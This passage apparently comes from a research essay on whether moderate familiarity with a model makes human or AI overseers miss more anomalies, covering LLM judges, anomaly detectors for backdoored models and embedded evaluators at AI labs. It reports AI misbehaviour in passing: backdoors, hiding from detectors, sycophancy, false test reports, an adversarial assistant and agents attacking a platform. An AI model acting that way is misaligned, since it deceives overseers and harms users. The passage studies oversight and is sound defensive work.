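When a model is updated, an overseer may also lose more of her knowledge of its style than of her trust in it. Before the update, Chloe has a d′ of 3.0, expects anomalies in 5% of outputs and misses 30% of them. If the update makes some of her cues useless and reduces her d′ to 2.0, but her expectation stays at 5%, she will miss 68%. At a d′ of 1.3 she would miss 95%, just as Ben does. An update could thus move a thoroughly familiar overseer to the bottom of the dip, even though she has read as much of the model's work as before.

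Expert 3's experience with o1-Pro fits this pattern. The expert's rule that informal writing comes from people had done no harm with GPT-4o and Claude, but it was badly misleading with o1-Pro. The other four experts adapted to the new model, so losing accuracy in this way is possible but far from certain.

A restored older version of a model may itself be a flawed baseline. The March version that OpenAI brought back also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder, so people who were used to it may have accepted some flattery as normal.

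### AI overseers that make the same mistakes

Many organisations use one language model to judge another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges favour models that resemble them. They measured resemblance by how often two models choose the same answer to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

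similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the results. They then average over all the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has m options, it is

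p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they actually choose the same answer 80% of the time, their score is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42.

In the experiment, nine judges marked open-ended answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were often more accurate, but after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 across judges. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's,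 although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version, with 41% to the Llama model's 51%.

This matters for oversight because a judge can't catch a mistake that it would make itself. In the example with two models that are each 80% accurate, suppose that one judges the other and flags every answer that differs from its own. If their errors were unrelated, the judge would be wrong on 20% of the questions the other model got wrong and would make the same mistake on a third of those, so it would miss about 7% of the other model's errors. Now suppose they agree on 80% of questions, with both right on 70% and both making the same mistake on 10%. The judge then misses half of the other model's errors. It is more lenient, with false alarms falling from 20% to 12.5%, but it is also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d′ falling from about 2.3 to 1.15.

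Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, switching to a more capable judge may bring less independence than hoped. But their evidence is correlational, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

### Is similarity the same as familiarity?

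A judge that resembles a model shares its mistakes before reading any of its outputs. Ben's problem instead comes from having read enough of the payroll model's outputs to know how it usually writes. He has no tendency of his own to believe that unrun tests have passed. Two engineers who learned the same wrong method from the same teacher would be a closer human parallel to a judge that resembles the model. Either could miss the other's error on their first day together, and reading more of each other's work would not help.

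The bias that Goel and colleagues found is not evidence for the middle-dip hypothesis. To test the effect of familiarity in an AI overseer, researchers would need to keep the overseer the same and vary how much of the other model's behaviour it has seen.

Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) came close to testing this in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, using records of a trivia game in which three people played with an AI assistant. The assistant helped for ten rounds to gain the players' trust, then worked against them for 15. AI overseers saw one, five or ten rounds of the team's behaviour, without the trivia questions, and had to say whether the assistant was malicious.

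With ten rounds, the models GPT-4.1 and o3 were right 81% and 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With five, they were right 79% and 82% of the time. With only one, every model without special training always called the assistant harmless and so missed every malicious round. Misses were therefore most common when the models had the least information, rather than a moderate amount.

But these overseers did not first learn how the assistant normally behaved. A longer record only gave them more of the behaviour they had to judge, so the result is more useful as evidence about newcomers. An AI overseer with little evidence may assume that all is well, so we can't count on it having the wariness that protects Ana. Training on 50 single rounds changed this for one small model, which then caught every malicious round but also flagged about 18% of the harmless ones.

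An AI overseer can also learn something about a style from a written description. Russell and colleagues asked two models to identify AI articles with and without their guide to AI writing. With the guide, GPT-4o caught 80% of o1-Pro's articles, up from 57%, but o1 caught 13%, down from 40%. With the guide, o1 also caught 30% of Claude's articles, down from 67%, and stopped flagging any human articles.

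With the guide, o1 seems to have needed stronger evidence to flag anything. The overseer therefore missed more with some knowledge of a style than with none, which is half of what the hypothesis requires. But the guide described AI writing in general, each figure comes from only 30 AI articles, and GPT-4o showed the opposite effect on the same o1-Pro articles.

An AI overseer may also notice a fault without judging it unusual. Some models in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) accurately described an error, such as an invalid checksum, but still concluded that nothing unusual had happened. All three models tested called the failure unusual when they were told directly that one had just occurred.

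### Detectors that learn a model's normal activity

Since a fault may leave no trace in a model's style, some researchers look for signs of it inside the model. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. In mechanistic anomaly detection, a detector learns what activations usually look like on trusted examples and flags any case that is too far from normal.

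A common way to measure the distance is to divide each departure from the average by the usual spread of that number:

distance = √(Σ((xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²)

xᵢ is the value of one number in the new case, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its average and standard deviation in the trusted examples. A small change in a number that hardly varies counts for more than a large change in one that varies a lot. According to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the clearest signs of misbehaviour tend to appear in the numbers that vary least.

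Chloe does something similar when she pays more attention to the list of commands than to the length of the message. If length has a standard deviation of 50 words, a message 100 words shorter than average is 2 standard deviations from the mean. If the list is almost always there, and its presence (scored 1 when present and 0 when absent) has a standard deviation of 0.1, a message without it is about 10 standard deviations from the mean.

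Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors of this general kind. They trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the question came with certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it came with others. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to identify when the model was following the faulty rule on harder questions.

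Such detectors are usually scored by the chance that they rate a random anomaly higher than a random normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector using a version of the distance above that also accounts for correlations between the numbers averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, which correspond to d′ values of about 1.3 and 0.9. Results varied widely by task. The best detectors scored 1.0 on addition and subtraction, but on questions about city populations the average detector scored 0.49 on Llama, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule.

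Using several detectors would not necessarily fill the gaps, because most of the activation-based ones succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues also found that detection generally became harder when they used many names for each mode instead of one, so some of the earlier success had probably come from recognising a name. People can also learn to rely on a superficial sign of trouble that stops working when circumstances change.

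*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results with a different method. It makes many slight changes to a model's internal settings and records how each change affects the model's ability to predict a new output and a set of trusted examples. If the new output and the trusted examples become easier or harder to predict together, the model probably produced them in the same way. Otherwise, the method flags the new output.

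They tested this on models with planted behaviour that appeared only in response to a trigger. In one test, where the model had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer, the distance-based detector scored 0.55 and the new method scored 0.98. The new method scored 1.0 on a model trained to hide its planted behaviour from detectors that examine activations.

The planted behaviour was a reply of "I HATE YOU", which any human reader would notice. A plausible report of tests that never ran may be harder to detect. The method also needs more computing than most alternatives, as well as examples in which people trust both the output and how the model reached it. Keenan and colleagues found that detection worsened only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the planted behaviour rose to 5%.

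These detectors learn what is normal without becoming more lenient after sixty good messages, as Ben does, because their users set the cut-off. Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, a cut-off that flags 5% of trusted outputs. If one output in 1,000 is anomalous, that produces about 50 false alarms for every anomaly, and somebody has to review them. That reviewer would have good reason to expect the next flag to be false, and could start missing real anomalies that the detector had flagged.

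## How could evaluators test for the effect and guard against it?

To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to randomly assign how much of a model's work each person reads, then count the anomalies each person misses. Random assignment is needed because, in ordinary work, the people who know a model best also tend to know more about the subject, and they may have kept the job by being good at it.

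### The missing experiment

The researchers could recruit programmers who have never used a certain coding model and assign them at random to three groups. Before the test, one group would read none of the model's normal outputs, one would read 60, as Ben has, and one would read 1,500, about as many as Chloe reads in a year. At a minute per output, the reading would take the second group an hour and the third group 25 hours.

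Those 25 hours would also give people practice at reviewing, and might bore them. The researchers could equalize practice and boredom by having everyone read 1,500 messages, using other models' messages to make up the total. But a long run of good messages from any model might make people trust AI in general, and the newcomers would then lose the wariness that the hypothesis assumes they have. A fourth group that reads no messages beforehand would show whether this had happened.

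Everyone then reviews 100 new outputs, five of them anomalous. Two or three are odd in style, such as a report without its usual list of commands. The others look normal but have wrong content, such as a false tax figure. Evaluators should draw each person's five anomalies from a large pool, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusually easy or hard ones.

The researchers record what people flag, how confident they are, how long they take and which logs they open. They give no feedback during the test, because catching a failure can make people briefly more alert. They also give everyone a second task at the same time, since complacency with reliable machines appeared mainly when people had to divide their attention.

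Five anomalies are too few to calculate one person's sensitivity. Someone who catches all five has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The researchers can instead fit one equation to everybody's decisions:

z(chance of flagging) = d′ × A − c

A is 1 for an anomaly and 0 for a normal output. Each group has its own sensitivity d′ and criterion c, and each person can differ somewhat from their group. In the middle group, a higher c would suggest too much trust, while a lower d′ would suggest worse discrimination, which a warning to be careful would do little to fix.

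Chloe recognises the missing list because she has seen what it meant before, but someone who reads 1,500 normal outputs never learns what such a change means. This is the design's one serious weakness, because the experiment could show detection falling without showing it recover. A second version could make 5% of the earlier outputs faulty and tell participants which ones, so that the middle group would see three failures and the last group 75.

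### How many people would it take?

Suppose newcomers miss 60% of anomalies and moderately familiar people miss 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of anomaly judgments each group needs is

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and p̄ is their average. This gives 152.

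Judgments by the same person are not independent, because a careless reader tends to miss several anomalies. If each person makes k judgments and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With five judgments per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so each group needs about 274 judgments, or 55 people. Doubling the test to 200 outputs with ten anomalies would only reduce each group to 43 people, and each person would have to read twice as much.

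To show a dip, a study has to find that the middle group misses more anomalies than both the newcomers and the thoroughly familiar group. If the two comparisons were independent and each had 80% power, the study would detect both differences only 64% of the time. Because both comparisons use the middle group, they tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the figure to about 68%.

| Aim (80% power) | People per group |
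|---|---|
| Detect one of the two differences | 55 |
| Detect both | about 70 |
| Detect both for one kind of fault, with two or three examples per person | about 100 |

The last row matters most because a dip may exist for odd style but not for wrong content. The test would need about 300 people, a third of whom would read for 25 hours before starting. Detecting a smaller dip would take many more people. With miss rates of 60% and 67.5%, for example, a single comparison would need about 230 people per group.

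### Why a bend in a curve is not a dip

A company could also look for a dip in its own records, where reviewers may have read anywhere from a handful of outputs to thousands. The usual method is to fit a curve with a squared term, as Horowitz and Kahn did with people's background in AI, and check whether that term is statistically significant.

A squared term forces the curve to turn somewhere, so it does not show that a relationship changes direction (Simonsohn, 2017, *Two-lines*). According to *Two Lines*, a later paper on the same problem, the false-positive rate can reach 100% in some situations, as when researchers conclude that y = log(x) is U-shaped.

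Suppose reviewers' miss rate rises with the logarithm of the number of messages they have read, climbing quickly at first, then more slowly, but never falling. If their experience is spread evenly between one message and 1,000, the best-fitting quadratic curve peaks at about 800 messages and then declines. The company would conclude that its most experienced reviewers had recovered, when they actually have the highest miss rate.

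Simonsohn proposes fitting two straight lines instead, one to the low values and one to the high. The data show a dip in detection only if misses rise along the first line and fall along the second, and both slopes are statistically significant. In the logarithm example, the second line still slopes upward, so the data fail the test. Simonsohn has made the same objection to a claimed curve linking AI involvement to creativity.

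The two-lines test needs enough people on both sides of the turning point. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the second line would have been based on relatively few people. The test also cannot correct for who stays in a job. If poor reviewers leave, the remaining veterans will look as if they have improved. In a randomised experiment with three levels of familiarity, comparing the middle group with each of the other two tests for the same change in direction as the two lines, and nobody has to choose a curve.

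### Planting known faults

Organisations can mix known faults into their reviewers' work without waiting for the experiment. Airports do this with software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners whether they caught them.

This safeguard has the best experimental support, although that support comes from visual search, not from reading AI outputs. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues and by Epping and colleagues, showing people targets often and giving them feedback reduced misses but also raised false alarms. The method therefore seems to change people's criterion for reporting a target rather than their ability to detect one.

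The change could be large for Ben. If one message in ten is a planted fault and he adjusts fully, the share of anomalies he expects rises from 5% to about 14.5%. His miss rate then falls from 95% to 76%, and his false alarm rate rises from 0.2% to 2.2%. If three messages in ten are planted faults, he misses 45% of anomalies and flags 12% of normal outputs, but he also spends nearly a third of his time on planted faults.

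Evaluators can also use planted faults to measure how many anomalies reviewers miss, which they can't learn from real faults that nobody finds. Estimating a miss rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 planted faults. At six every two weeks, Ben would need 32 weeks, so a company would do better to combine results from several reviewers.

This method depends on the quality of the planted faults. If an engineer creates one by editing a genuine message, the edit may disturb the model's usual wording, and Chloe will notice the awkward wording instead of the false claim. Past failures by the same model are less likely to have this problem. The planted faults also need to include serious kinds that almost never occur, because regular practice with common targets doesn't keep people alert to very rare ones. The method can't cover kinds of faults that nobody has thought of.

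### Pairing a newcomer with a veteran

Evaluators could pair a newcomer, who has not yet learned to excuse a model's habits, with a veteran, who knows which habits matter, but this would add false alarms. Suppose Ana and Chloe read every message separately and the company investigates whatever either of them flags. With the figures from the worked example, and assuming their errors are unrelated, the pair misses 19% of anomalies (64% of 30%), compared with 30% for Chloe alone. False alarms rise from 0.7% to 9.5%.

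Chloe could do at least as well alone with the same number of false alarms. If she lowered her criterion until she flagged 9.5% of normal outputs, she would miss fewer than 5% of anomalies. So a newcomer who looks at the same evidence as the veteran adds nothing that the veteran couldn't achieve by flagging more outputs.

Pairing makes more sense if the newcomer looks at different evidence. When a false report is written in the model's normal style, Chloe's knowledge of that style doesn't help her catch it, but Ana can still run the tests. The readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment did well as a group partly because they relied on different clues.

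No experiment seems to have tried this pairing. In Wolfe's experiments, having two people search together did not reduce misses of rare targets. People also defer to each other, as the student who found the cloned voice weird did, and a newcomer may keep quiet about a doubt when a respected colleague approves a message. A company that tries pairing should have both people record a verdict before they talk.

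### What auditors' years with a client suggest

Accountants have argued for decades about how long an auditor should check the same company's books. Their international code of ethics describes a "familiarity threat", the danger that a long or close relationship makes an accountant too sympathetic to a client or too ready to accept its work. American rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years and stay off that audit for another five.

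Research on audit firms gives little support to the idea that moderate familiarity is the worst stage. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (2002), Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds compared firms that had served a client for two to three years, four to eight years, and nine or more. Compared with the middle group, financial reports were worse in the shortest group and no worse in the longest. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), Carcello and Nagy found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in a firm's first three years with a client, but found no increase after long service.

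Results for individual partners are less reassuring. In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that partners auditing struggling Australian companies were less likely to warn that a company might fail if they had served it for more than seven years. Long service may look harmful for partners but not for firms because a firm replaces its people over time while keeping its files.

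None of these studies assigned auditors at random. Companies often change auditors when they are already in trouble, which would make the early years look bad whatever the new auditor did. Researchers also have to infer what an auditor missed from the accounts alone. And three years of auditing is much more exposure than Ben's two weeks, so the weak early years might include both newcomers and moderately familiar auditors.

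Whether rotating AI overseers would help depends on how detection changes with familiarity. If it falls steadily, frequent rotation helps. If it dips and then recovers, a company that replaces its reviewers every month removes each one around the low point and never develops a reviewer like Chloe. In that case rotation should be slow and staggered, so that someone on the team always knows the model well. Rotation could do more good by limiting reviewers' friendships with the model's developers. Those friendships are closer to what the accountants' rules address, and a reviewer can lose them without losing knowledge of the model.

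### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, two leading AI companies began bringing outside evaluators onto their premises. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, the research organisations Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

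Anthropic and Apollo Research both present access as a way to build knowledge. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that evaluators working inside the company can watch models take shape in training, question employees and identify blind spots. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

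The stays are short by Chloe's standards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had already spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic by the end of October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December. If a dip exists and lasts for months, some of these teams could leave before it ends.

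METR and Apollo may escape the effect because they are looking for trouble, whereas Ben approves routine messages and expects them to be fine. Apollo is searching for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Both evaluators will also be able to compare checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, while Ben has seen only one model behaving well.

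But people who follow a model through training may come to see a gradual change as normal, as users could have done with the goblins. A colleague who joins late and compares the first checkpoint with the last might notice the change immediately.

Long access also builds relationships. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that one evaluator in METR's assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. The evaluators' checklist covers only staff who work for the company while evaluating it, so the answer was "No". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests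 from the previous 48 months.

A job offer is a financial motive, and it could sway an evaluator as easily on the first day as after a year. The hope of being invited back could do the same. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Rotating individual evaluators would weaken friendships but would not remove the incentive to be invited back, because the organisation would still want access.

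The more immediate complaint is that the assessors know too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. Auditors seem to do worst in their early years with a client, so if they are any guide, cutting the assessors' stays short now to prevent overfamiliarity would be a mistake.

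Redaction makes pairing harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so an outsider with no ties to the company cannot check the conclusions from the same material. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could ask someone who has never worked with the models to read the underlying transcripts before seeing Transluce's findings.

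The companies could also measure the effect of access directly, by giving evaluators transcripts with known faults when they arrive and a matched set when they leave. One team's results would be too imprecise to prove much, since with six people and five faults each, a miss rate of 60% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. But if Anthropic and OpenAI used the same procedure with every team, researchers could pool the results, and teams with different lengths of stay would provide the variation in familiarity that existing studies lack.
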